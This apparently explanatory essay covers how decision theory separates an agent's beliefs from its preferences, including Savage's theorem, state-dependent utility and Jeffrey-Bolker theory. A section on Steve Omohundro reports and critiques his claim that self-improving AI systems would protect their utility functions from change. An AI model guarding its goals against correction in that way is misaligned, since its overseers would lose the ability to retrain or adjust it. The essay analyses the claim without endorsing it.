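# Separating preferences from beliefs in rational agents, and whether a self-modifying system would keep them apart

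## What it means to keep preferences apart from beliefs

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent chooses when it cannot be sure what will happen. The theory represents what the agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and what it believes with a subjective probability distribution, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each way the world might be. Economists call the distribution subjective because two agents may assign different probabilities to the same possibility. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the agent receives new evidence, it revises its probabilities but not its utilities.

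John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the modern theory in 1944 for gambles with known odds, such as roulette. Leonard Savage, and later Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, extended it to cases like horse races, where the agent has to supply the odds itself. People fit the theory poorly, and behavioural economics studies how they depart from it. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that machines would fit it much better, because any AI system able to rewrite itself would end up with this two-part form, whatever its original design. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) added that such systems would come to represent their goals as explicit utility functions. Whether he was right depends partly on what "separate" means, because the word covers three properties and an agent can have one without the others.

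### The fruit-gathering machine

Suppose a machine gathers fruit and can visit one field a day. It values a full basket at 10, a half basket at 4 and an empty one at 0. The south field is certain to yield a half basket. The north field yields a full basket if its trees are bearing fruit and nothing if they are bare, and the machine assigns a probability of 0.3 to the trees bearing fruit. Going south has an expected value of 4 and going north has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, so the machine goes south.

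The machine then finds animal tracks that are three times as likely to appear when the northern trees are bearing as when they are bare. It conditions on the tracks using Bayes' rule, which means that it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The weights are 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for bearing and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for bare, so the new probability of fruit is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.5625. Going north now scores 5.625 against 4 for the south, so the machine goes north. A full basket is still worth 10 to it, and the tracks changed only the probability of fruit, raising it past 0.4, the point at which the two fields score the same.

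The utility numbers get their meaning from that break-even point. A half basket is worth 4, on a scale from 0 to 10, because the machine is indifferent between a sure half basket and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of a full one and a 0.6 chance of nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits this way of measuring utility to Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, and later to von Neumann and Morgenstern. A ranking of outcomes alone would not be enough to determine the machine's choice. If a full basket were worth 14, the ranking would stay the same, but the north would score 4.2 even before the tracks appeared, and the machine would go north. The agent's choices don't fix the zero or the unit of the scale. If every utility were doubled and increased by 1, so that the baskets were worth 21, 9 and 1, the machine would make the same choices.

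### Three senses of separation

An observer who sees only that the machine goes south before the tracks and north after them might guess that it started with a probability of 0.3 and values a half basket at 4. He might equally guess 0.6 and 7. With the second pair, the north scores 6 against 7 at first, and after the tracks the probability rises to about 0.82 and the north scores 8.2 against 7. Both guesses therefore fit both trips. The observer can find out which guess is right by offering the machine a choice between a sure half basket and a gamble with known odds, such as a fair coin toss for a full basket or nothing. The machine will take the toss, which is worth 5, if it values a half basket at 4, but will refuse if it values a half basket at 7. An agent has *unique decomposition* when only one pair of probability and utility, up to the scale of utility, fits its choices over a wide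 enough range of offers.

*Independent updating* means that, over time, evidence changes the agent's beliefs but not what it wants for its own sake, and that what it wants does not bias what it believes. An agent violates the first part if it stops caring about full baskets because it finds the northern trees bare. Wishful thinking violates the second part, since the agent believes something more strongly because it would like it to be true.

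*Separate storage* means that the agent's mechanism stores beliefs in one part and preferences in another, so that an engineer or the agent itself can change one without changing the other.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a machine could consist only of a long table, with one row for every combination of offers and tracks and an action in each row. Its designer worked out the actions from the original probabilities and utilities, then discarded those numbers. The table is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. An observer who tests the machine thoroughly will recover a probability of 0.3 for the north and utilities of 10, 4 and 0 for the baskets, and the machine's choices before and after it sees the tracks will fit the same utilities. So the machine has unique decomposition and, as far as behaviour can show, updates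 independently. But it contains no number for the worth of a full basket. To change that worth, the designer would have to rewrite every row it influenced.

Conversely, it is just as easy to build a machine that stores probabilities and utilities separately but doesn't update them independently. Suppose it has a register for each, and a line of code that adds 0.2 to the probability of any outcome worth more than 8. Its probability of a full basket in the north rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the north scores 5, and the machine walks there without any tracks to justify the trip. If the owner lowers the value of a full basket to 5, the probability drops back to 0.3, although nobody has learned anything about the trees. Even a machine whose registers are separate and update independently can lack a unique decomposition to an observer, if the only choices it ever faces are the two trips that both of the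 observer's guesses predict.

Some of the confusion comes from an older ambiguity in the word "preference". Many economists use it only for a pattern of choice, a view known as revealed preference theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. The table has preferences in the economists' sense, but it is unclear which part of it could be the judgment that the philosophers' sense requires.

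### A machine that keeps only scores

A more realistic way to lose the distinction is to learn from results. Suppose a machine stores one number for each action, 5.625 for going north and 4 for going south, and takes the action with the higher number. Each number is a cached value, a score learned from past results that does not record which part came from belief and which from desire. The 5.625 could reflect a 0.5625 chance of something worth 10 or a 0.9375 chance of something worth 6.

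The score-keeping machine and the original one behave alike until something changes. If a full basket becomes worth only 5, the original machine changes one entry, recomputes the value of going north as 0.5625 × 5, or about 2.8, and goes south at once because that is less than 4. The score-keeping machine has no entry for the value of a basket, so it keeps going north until poorer returns bring its score for the north below 4. If every trip moves the stored score a tenth of the way toward what the trip brought in, this takes nine trips with average luck. The score-keeping machine also has nowhere to store news about the world, such as a report that a storm has stripped the northern trees, which the original machine would record by setting a probability to 0.

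An experimenter can therefore test for separate storage from behaviour alone, by changing what an outcome is worth to the agent, allowing no further trials, and seeing whether its choice changes. Passing this test doesn't prove that the agent stores preferences and beliefs separately, because a large enough lookup table could also pass if it had rows for every revaluation the experimenter might think of.

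### Ends and means

When the tracks appeared, the machine's ranking of the two fields reversed. This is consistent with independent updating, because the evidence changed only an *instrumental* preference. The machine favours a field because of what it believes the trip will bring. Its *fundamental preferences* are over baskets, and the tracks did not change those.

Philosophers usually use "intrinsic" for what this report calls "fundamental." Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) distinguishes final goals from subgoals and notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that a rational person forms an instrumental desire for something when she concludes that it would make something else she wants more likely. The new desire is stronger the more she wants the end and the more useful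 the means seems. In the machine, the corresponding strength is 0.5625 times 10.

Real cases are messier than the machine for two reasons. First, a person can want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, but also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If he found a cure for insomnia, only the second part of his wish should go away. Second, some desires are what the encyclopedia calls realizer desires, where the thing wanted is an instance of the end rather than a step toward it. For example, someone may hold his tongue because that is what being civil amounts to on that occasion. Realizer desires depend on belief as much as instrumental ones do. A change in choice alone therefore doesn't show that evidence has altered a fundamental preference, because the evidence may have altered a belief about means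 or about what counts as an instance of the end.

### Hume, and the direction of fit

The idea that belief and desire play different roles is much older than decision theory. Its best-known source is David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He divided reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration, as in mathematics, deals with relations between ideas, and a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay a debt. Reasoning about matters of fact discovers causes and effects, but learning that two things are connected doesn't move a person who is indifferent to both. Reason can direct an impulse that comes from somewhere else. Likewise, if every basket is set to 0, no probability gives the fruit-gathering machine a reason to go to one field rather than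 the other.

Hume's second argument was that a passion is not a copy of anything, so it cannot be true or false. It can go wrong only when a false judgment accompanies it, either because the person supposes something exists that does not or because he picks means that will not work. For example, Hume may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." He loses an instrumental desire based on a belief about the fruit's taste, but he still likes good flavours. Hume repeated the main claim in his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, where he wrote that matters of fact that excite neither desire nor aversion cannot be a motive to action.

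Scholars disagree about how much of the modern "Humean" doctrine, that belief alone cannot motivate action, is Hume's own. *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* concludes that he has no place in the modern debates. A good part of the doctrine's appeal comes from an example that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave in 1957. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the men differ in how they correct a mismatch. The detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit: beliefs are meant to fit the world, while desires are meant to make the world fit them.

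Schueler (2013), in *Direction of Fit*, notes that some philosophers have hoped to use this difference to prove Hume's claim. They argue that beliefs have one direction of fit, motivating states have the other, and no single state can have both, so no belief can motivate. The proof depends on the third step, which Michael Smith defended in 1994 by defining the two states through their behaviour. On his account, a belief that something is true tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not, while a desire for it to be true tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. Iain Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, replies that neither half of this account holds. Someone who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion rightly goes on believing that they are equal while they look unequal. And desires can fade once a person sees that they will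 go unmet. Law cites Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women typically rated their health above the men's, though it was no better. Sen thought the women had adapted to poorer care.

Law then challenges the third step directly. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you come to believe it, you have evidence against the belief and a prudential reason to keep it. Two kinds of norm therefore apply to a single state. That is true, but it proves less than Law needs, because the example gives you a reason to hold the belief without showing the belief guiding what you do. The cached score is a better counterexample. The number 5.625 moves up or down to match what the north field yields, as a belief should, and it also sends the machine north, as a desire would. A Humean can answer that some other part of the machine must have graded each basket on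 its return, and that the desire lies in that grading. This seems right for a machine that is still learning. Once learning stops and the grader is gone, however, the score still directs the machine with no separate desire behind it.

On Anscombe's picture, we can sort a state as a belief or a preference once we know how it responds to a mismatch with the world. But some of an agent's states may not sort cleanly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus even on what the metaphor literally means. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't guarantee a clean separation either. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and Bostrom uses Hume to support it. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether a particular agent keeps its preferences apart from its beliefs. Bostrom allows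 that it could be true even of a system too alien to have anything like beliefs and desires.

### What Omohundro claimed

Omohundro told the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007 that a rational economic agent must have a utility function and a subjective probability distribution, and that in this model the two are "quite separate from one another". He said the agent represents them separately and uses them in very different ways. His example was a chess program whose utility for a possible future is the number of games it wins there. He defined both terms more exactly at Stanford on 24 October. Utility is a real-valued function over possible futures. Probability covers both the present state of the world and the likely effects of the agent's own actions, and the agent updates it by Bayes' theorem after seeing what happened. At a Foresight Institute meeting on 4 November,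 Omohundro called the separation fundamental to the framework. He said it also mattered in practice because AI research had concentrated on getting beliefs right, and somebody now had to decide what the preferences should be.

Omohundro's talks use all three senses of separation without distinguishing them. Bayesian revision with a fixed utility function is independent updating, and "represented separately" means separate storage. The theorem on which he rested his case concerns only behavior. In his Stanford wording, an agent that does not behave "as if" it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some probability distribution, is open to losing resources for nothing. The long table behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, yet it stores no utility function. Omohundro did give a reason to store one, remarking at the Foresight meeting that an explicit utility function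 takes few resources to hold and rules out circular preferences. (The transcript has him speaking of representing "beliefs" as a utility function, presumably a slip for preferences.) How many resources it would take in a real system is an empirical question, and he gave no measurements.

He drew two further conclusions. The first was that self-improving systems must converge on the two-part form from any starting point, because other designs waste resources. A system that went through many rounds of improvement and kept its cached scores or its plain policy, at no loss to itself, would be evidence against this. The second was that such systems protect their utility functions, because a successor with other utilities would work for other ends. This second conclusion has a clear meaning only for systems that store their utilities separately from their beliefs. The score-keeping machine has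 no utility function to protect. It could protect its scores, but that would freeze its beliefs about the north field along with its preference for full baskets.

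## Theorems that recover beliefs and preferences from choices

The theorem behind Omohundro's claim is a representation theorem, which starts from comparisons and gives the conditions under which numbers can represent them. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* explains the idea with length. Suppose that of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other, and that these comparisons never run in a circle. Then we can give each rod a number so that the longer of two rods always has the larger number. The numbers work because their order matches the order of the rods, not because the rods themselves contain numbers.

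Most representation theorems also have a uniqueness part, which establishes how much the numbers could change and still fit. If we can only compare the lengths of rods, any numbers in the right order will do. If we can also lay rods end to end, we can choose only the unit. In decision theory, an agent's preferences among acts replace the comparisons between rods, and the numbers are probabilities and utilities. Whether the agent has a unique decomposition into probabilities and utilities depends on the uniqueness part.

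### Savage's theorem

*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem to two earlier lines of work. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in effect took the value of money for granted and derived probabilities from the bets an agent would accept. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between gambles with known odds. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, without assuming either.

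Savage's agent faces *states*, the ways the world might be, and *consequences*, the outcomes it might end up with. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. For the fruit-gathering machine, the northern trees are bearing fruit in one state and bare in the other. Going south is an act that yields half a basket in both states. Going north yields a full basket if the northern trees are bearing and an empty one if they are bare. Savage requires the agent to rank every such function, even those that no field offers, such as one that yields a full basket only when the northern trees are bare.

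The theorem has seven axioms:

- P1: The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- P2: If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, it makes no difference to the agent's choice between them what those shared consequences are.
- P3: If the agent prefers one consequence to another outright, it also prefers to receive the first rather than the second in any event that matters to its choices at all.
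- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: The agent is not indifferent between all consequences.
- P6: The agent can divide the states into events so small that changing the consequence on any one of them does not reverse a strict preference.
- P7: If the agent likes an act at least as much as every consequence another act could yield, it likes the first act at least as much as the second.

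Savage proved that for any agent that satisfies his postulates, there is a probability π and a utility function u such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher expected utility. With finitely many states, the expected utility of f is the sum over states s of π(s) × u(f(s)). Savage's own version uses an integral because P6 requires infinitely many states. In the standard statement of the theorem, π is also unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

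The proof recovers probability first. An observer lets the agent choose between getting a full basket if event X happens and getting the same basket if event Y happens, and takes the choice to show which event the agent thinks more likely. P4 guarantees that the agent would choose the same event if the prize were a half basket. P6 then lets the observer divide the states into, say, a thousand equally likely pieces, so that an event as likely as 300 of them together has a probability of 0.3. Once the observer has the probabilities, every act is a gamble with known odds, and the observer can measure utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

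Ramsey had worked in the opposite direction, as *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth, 2023) explains. Once he had the utilities, he looked for a best, a middling and a worst outcome (b, m and w) such that the agent is indifferent between m for certain and a bet that gives b if event E happens and w if it does not. The probability of E is then (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)). If the machine is indifferent between a sure half basket and a trip north, the formula yields (4 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.4, its break-even point.

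### Where the separation comes in

P3 and P4 are the main axioms that separate belief from preference. P3 requires the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state, and P4 requires it to rank bets the same way whatever the prize. If either fails, the observer cannot infer a sensible ranking of events by likelihood from the agent's bets.

Both axioms restrict preferences, but Savage's uniqueness claim also needs the assumption that a given consequence has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* says that the axioms do not imply this assumption and calls it "devoid of behavioral content." Without it, the choices of an agent that satisfies every axiom can fit infinitely many probability distributions.

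Suppose the first machine assigns a probability of 0.5 to wet weather and 0.5 to dry, and values a full basket at 10, a half basket at 4 and an empty one at 0 in any weather. A second machine assigns 0.8 to wet weather and 0.2 to dry. It multiplies those utilities by 0.625 when the weather is wet and by 2.5 when it is dry, so it values fruit four times as much in dry weather. An act that yields a full basket if it is wet and a half basket if it is dry scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 for the first machine and 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 for the second. The scores agree for every other act too, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5. The two machines therefore make the same choices, and an observer who assumed utilities that don't depend on the weather would conclude that both assign a probability of 0.5 to wet weather.

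The example generalises to any number of states. An agent with probability π and utility u makes the same choices as an agent with any other probability φ that gives every state a positive probability, provided the second agent's utility in each state s is u multiplied by π(s)/φ(s). Probability times utility is the same for both agents, because φ(s) × (π(s)/φ(s)) × u(x) = π(s) × u(x). Choices therefore determine only the product of probability and utility, up to a common unit and constants that cancel out of every comparison.

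Watching the machines learn does not help tell them apart. Suppose both see a cloud that is three times as likely to appear before wet weather as before dry. The first machine's probability of wet weather rises to 0.75, and the second's rises to about 0.92. In both machines, conditioning on the cloud triples the weight of the wet state relative to the dry one, so they still agree on every choice. Both also satisfy independent updating, since neither changes its utilities. The coin toss from the fruit-gathering example would not help either, because both of the observer's guesses in that example assumed that a basket was worth the same whether or not the trees were bearing fruit.

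### The man whose wife was ill

Aumann (1987) raised the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, using the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill. The economist Jacques Drèze later published their exchange. Baccelli (2015) develops the case in detail in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, where Mrs. Smith faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what her husband, a surgeon, really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to work it out from his bets.

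Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife's operation has an even chance of success, and x dollars are worth x to him if she lives. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change what money is worth to him.

A cautious husband would become more averse to risk if his wife died, so that x dollars would be worth only √x to him instead of x. He gives her death a probability of 0.5. The theorist offers him a $100 prize for a correct bet either on her death or on a narrow event that has a probability of 0.1 in his view and can happen only if she lives. The bet on the narrow event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the narrow event. If the prize is $9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, and he bets on her death. Because his choice changes with the prize, the theorist cannot tell from it which event he thinks is more likely. This change violates P4,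 but it is not irrational to become more cautious after losing one's wife.

An ascetic husband violates P3 because, if his wife died, he would give up worldly things and regard money as a burden, worth −x. He would rather bet on an impossible event than on her death, because the impossible bet will never pay him.

The other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's axioms. A devastated husband would find money worthless if his wife died, so he has no reason to bet on her death. Using Savage's method, the theorist concludes that he thinks her death is impossible. A downhearted husband would enjoy money half as much if she died. He believes she has a 50% chance of living, so in his bets her survival has a weight of 0.5 × 1 and her death a weight of 0.5 × 0.5. The theorist therefore concludes that he gives her a two-thirds chance of living. These two cases damage the uniqueness claim more than the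 first two, because the theorem applies to them and yields the wrong probability.

Savage replied that the consequences were badly described, and that the theory should treat fifty dollars after a successful operation and fifty dollars after a failed one as different consequences. This reasonably describes what Mr. Smith cares about, but it makes his beliefs harder to measure. Savage measures beliefs by moving a single prize from one event to another and observing where the agent would rather have it. A prize that includes the wife's survival cannot be moved to a state in which she dies. Baccelli notes that the redescribed theory therefore requires preferences over impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. He also objects that the reply rules out state-dependent utility, though insurance economists routinely assume that what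 money is worth to people depends on their health.

Herman Rubin's *A weak system of axioms for "rational" behavior and the nonseparability of utility from prior* (1987) proves that, under axioms weaker than Savage's, an agent's choices do not separate its prior probabilities from its utilities. The axioms do not require utilities to be comparable across states. If an agent evaluates actions consistently within each state but does not know which state holds, it must still rank the actions by a weighted sum, or integral, of its utilities in the separate states. The separation fails because each state's weight combines its prior probability with the scale of utility in that state.

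*State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, showed that the probabilities recovered from an agent's choices can depend on which prize is assumed to have constant utility. In a simplified version of their example, there are two states, and a dollar is worth 100 yen in the first and 150 in the second. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between winning a dollar in one state and winning a dollar in the other. If we assume that dollars have constant utility, her probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. But 100 yen is worth a dollar in the first state and only about 67 cents in the second, so if we assume instead that yen have constant utility, her probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Both currencies pass Savage's tests, even though they cannot both have constant utility.

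Some decision theorists respond by giving up on the separation. They represent the agent by a value for each consequence in each state, which combines belief and desire by multiplication, without separating the two. Baccelli accepts that such values are enough to predict many kinds of economic behaviour. But they are not enough for Mrs. Smith, who wants to know her husband's opinion rather than his bets. They would also not be enough for an engineer who wanted to edit the two weather machines, which agree on every choice before the edit. If she set the value of a full basket to 10 and an empty one to 0 in both machines, whatever the weather, the first would treat wet and dry weather as equally likely, while the second would prefer to bet on wet weather.

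### Adding more evidence

An agent's choices can reveal more if it is able to influence the state. Economists call this situation moral hazard, after insurance customers who grow careless about fire once they have a policy. Drèze argued that such agents reveal their beliefs fully, and the economist Edi Karni later made a similar claim with a different model. The weather machines show why this is plausible. If each is promised a full basket whatever the weather and given a lever that it believes raises the probability of dry weather by 0.1, the first machine has no reason to pull it. The second values a full basket at 6.25 in wet weather and 25 in dry, so pulling the lever raises its expected value by 0.1 × (25 − 6.25) = 1.875. The lever distinguishes the machines, but only for an observer who already knows what they believe it does, which is one of the beliefs he would have to measure.

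Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, denies that influence is enough in general. He considers an observer who sees an agent's bets but not the actions by which she influences events. For example, suppose a manager decides whether an employee gets promoted, and she is offered two bets. Both pay $100 if he isn't promoted. If he is, one pays $50 and the other pays nothing. She is indifferent between the bets because she will block the promotion and collect $100 either way. An observer who didn't know about her power might conclude that she thought the promotion impossible.

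In Baccelli's model, the agent chooses the most profitable action for each bet, so the value of a bet is its highest expected utility over the set of probabilities she can bring about. The same formula describes an agent with no influence who has a set of probabilities in mind and always judges a bet by the most favourable one. An observer who sees only bets therefore cannot tell whether the agent has influence or is just optimistic. Drèze avoided this problem by adding lotteries with known odds, and Karni by assuming that the observer can see the agent's actions, so both relied on more evidence than Savage had.

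In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Karni and Schmeidler sought to derive both probabilities and state-dependent utilities from preferences over acts. In the version that Baccelli presents, the theorist asks Mr. Smith about hypothetical lotteries as well as real bets. One lottery might offer a 0.7 chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and a 0.3 chance of "$80 and the operation has failed." Because the chances are given, his answers depend on his utilities and not on his beliefs. For the downhearted husband, the answers show that a dollar is worth half as much if his wife dies. His real bets give survival and death weights in the ratio 0.5 to 0.25. Dividing these weights by the utilities, 1 and 0.5, gives 0.5 and 0.5, so he believes that survival and death are equally likely.

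The method requires the husband to rank prizes within each state the same way in the hypothetical questions as in the real bets. It recovers the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It can show that the devastated husband is indifferent to money after his wife's death and has not ruled her death out, but it cannot determine how likely he thinks her death is.

Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, compare this approach with a related one from 1983 by Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind. The 1983 approach relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability and, unlike the earlier one, does not guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler also worked within Savage's framework, without hypothetical lotteries, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. They obtained utilities that vary with events and probabilities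 that are not unique, and gave an economic reason for picking one distribution.

Uniqueness requires hypothetical preferences, some of which do not correspond to any possible choice. Mr. Smith has to say whether he would prefer a lottery that gives his wife a 0.9 chance or one that gives her a 0.4 chance, and nobody can offer him that choice. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. If he is right, an economist who counts only choices as evidence cannot claim to have found an agent's beliefs.

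The remaining approach is to measure belief without relying on choices. Mrs. Smith could ask her husband whether he thinks she is more likely to live or die. A tradition going back to Bernard Koopman in 1940 starts from such comparisons and derives numerical probabilities when the comparisons are orderly and rich enough. Elliott calls such approaches epistemic, because they rely on how beliefs relate to each other. He prefers approaches that rely on how beliefs combine with desires to produce choices, because he thinks they make better sense of what Bayesian theories assume about the numbers. Direct questions avoid the problem of state-dependent utility, but the observer has to trust the answers, and many agents cannot answer.

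*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) uses a different kind of report, on how welcome an agent would find various pieces of news. In its example, a researcher named Eve has submitted a paper and cares only whether the journal accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. She may hope to get Alice rather than Bob as editor if Alice is more likely to accept it. But news that the paper is accepted should please her just as much as news that it is accepted and Alice handled it. If the second pleases her more, she also cares who handles the paper. Such reports can therefore provide evidence against the assumption of constant utility, which choices alone could not. The second weather machine would fail this test, since it would rather learn that it had a full basket in dry weather than a full basket in wet weather.

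Even this evidence does not separate belief from desire if it concerns only one act. Samet and Schmeidler show that the same reports can fit higher probabilities of acceptance when Alice or Bob handles the paper, if Eve values better outcomes by a smaller margin. They recover a unique pair of probabilities and utilities only when they add reports about many different acts and require the reports to be consistent. Richard Jeffrey's earlier theory also ranks news, and it mixes probability and utility in further ways.

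### When the agent may be irrational

Unlike the agents so far, real people often aren't rational, as the economist Maurice Allais showed with a pair of choices. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of one million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of five million. The second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

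Neth argues that such people may still have definite probabilities, which they presumably use when weighing up the gambles. His method keeps Savage's simple bets, in which the agent places one prize on one of two events, but does not require the agent to maximise expected utility or even to be able to compare most options. It recovers a probability without first finding a utility function. This avoids some strong assumptions, but the method still needs a prize that is equally good in every state, so the downhearted husband's bets, taken at face value, would still be misleading about his beliefs.

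Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption of rationality entirely in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent's policy into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's beliefs, reasoning and mistakes. A pair fits the agent if the planner turns the reward function into the observed policy.

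Many pairs of planner and reward fit any given policy. For the fruit-gathering machine, the sensible pair is a competent planner and a reward for fruit. But an equally competent planner would produce the same behaviour if the reward were 1 for doing whatever the machine does and 0 for anything else. So would a planner that always does the worst thing it can, given the opposite reward. A planner could also ignore its reward and follow a fixed list of instructions, in which case any reward, or none, would fit the machine's behaviour.

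Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the silly pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Feeding the reward from the simplest pair that fits into its planner produces the policy, so the policy needs a program at most slightly longer than the pair's. Adding a short, fixed set of instructions to a program for the policy then produces any of the silly pairs. A silly pair is therefore at most a constant amount more complex than the simplest pair, and that constant does not depend on how complicated the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the silly ones, because it must record which parts of the agent's behaviour are mistakes, and the policy alone does not contain that information.

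Their own answer was that an observer needs normative assumptions, such as that people who show regret have probably made a mistake. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually make a strong assumption of this kind, for example that the agent errs at random and less often when more is at stake. This assumption rules out the planner that always does the worst, but it leads to wrong conclusions about agents whose errors follow some other pattern.

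Daniel Kokotajlo objected in 2019 that the argument would prove too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by splitting it into laws and initial conditions. By the same reasoning, writing the whole history into the "laws" and leaving the initial conditions empty would be nearly as simple as the best split. Since simplicity does seem to help physicists find the laws, he thought it might help with preferences too. The comparison suggests that program length is a poor measure of how good an explanation is, but it doesn't supply a better one. Physicists also have an advantage, because they can test proposed laws on new systems with different initial conditions. The equivalent for preferences would be to give the same planner a new reward, which an observer can do only if they can find the reward inside the agent.

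### Conduct and mechanism

Savage's theorem still shows that if an agent satisfies the axioms, one probability distribution and one utility function summarise all its choices, including choices nobody has yet offered it. If the agent violates the axioms in the way Allais described, no such summary exists. An observer can test the axioms with finitely many choices and may find that the agent violates them. An observer who also assumes constant utility can identify the probabilities and utilities in the summary.

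None of this implies that an agent stores its beliefs and preferences separately, because the axioms constrain only preferences between acts, and a lookup table of actions can satisfy them all. Neth distinguishes two views of the probabilities that the theorem derives in such cases. Constructivists, including Savage, define an agent's probabilities by its preferences, so the table has probabilities in the only sense they recognise. Realists think that probabilities are something beyond preferences, which only help us measure them, so a realist needs a reason other than the theorem to believe that the agent has any.

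This limits Omohundro's argument from lost resources. The two weather machines satisfy the same axioms and make the same choices, so in the same circumstances they gain and lose the same amounts of fruit. So does a table that copies their choices, apart from the resources needed to build and run it. A self-improving system would need another reason to store its beliefs and preferences separately. One possible reason, which Omohundro mentioned, is that storing them this way takes few resources.

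## Theories and designs in which probability and utility mix

Savage could separate probability from utility because his agent ranks every assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that nobody could arrange. Richard Jeffrey dropped that requirement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and as a result his theory separates the two less sharply. Some designers of artificial agents have gone further and encoded the agent's preferences in the same probability model that it uses to predict the world.

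### Ranking news instead of acts

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "I go north," by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. The *desirability* of a proposition is the agent's expected utility given that the proposition is true. If we treat a proposition A as a set of possible worlds, its desirability D(A) is the sum of P(w) × D(w) over the worlds w in A, divided by P(A). Acts are propositions too, and the agent performs the one it would most like to learn it was performing.

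In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) explains the appeal of this approach with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does, she might drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms for Jeffrey's theory, assumed that every proposition can be split further in this way. An agent that fits his axioms therefore has no list of final outcomes with fixed values, such as the fruit-gathering machine's 10, 4 and 0. Broome leaves open whether complete possible worlds could serve as final outcomes, but Bolker's assumption excludes propositions that are true in only one world.

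Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that an agent can keep its actual beliefs about what causes what. His agent only combines propositions with "or" and "not," whereas Savage's has to rank gambles such as "fine weather if this coin lands heads," although no coin controls the weather.

Besides requiring a complete and continuous ranking, Bolker used two axioms. *Averaging* requires that if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" falls between them in the ranking. *Impartiality* requires a test of whether A and B are equally likely to give the same answer whichever third proposition it uses, much as Savage's P4 requires an agent's bets to be independent of the prize. In the test, the agent would welcome A and B equally, and the third proposition, C, is better news that is incompatible with both. If A is less likely than B, "A or C" is more welcome than "B or C," because C accounts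 for more of its probability. If the two combinations are equally welcome, A and B must be equally likely.

### One ranking, many pairs

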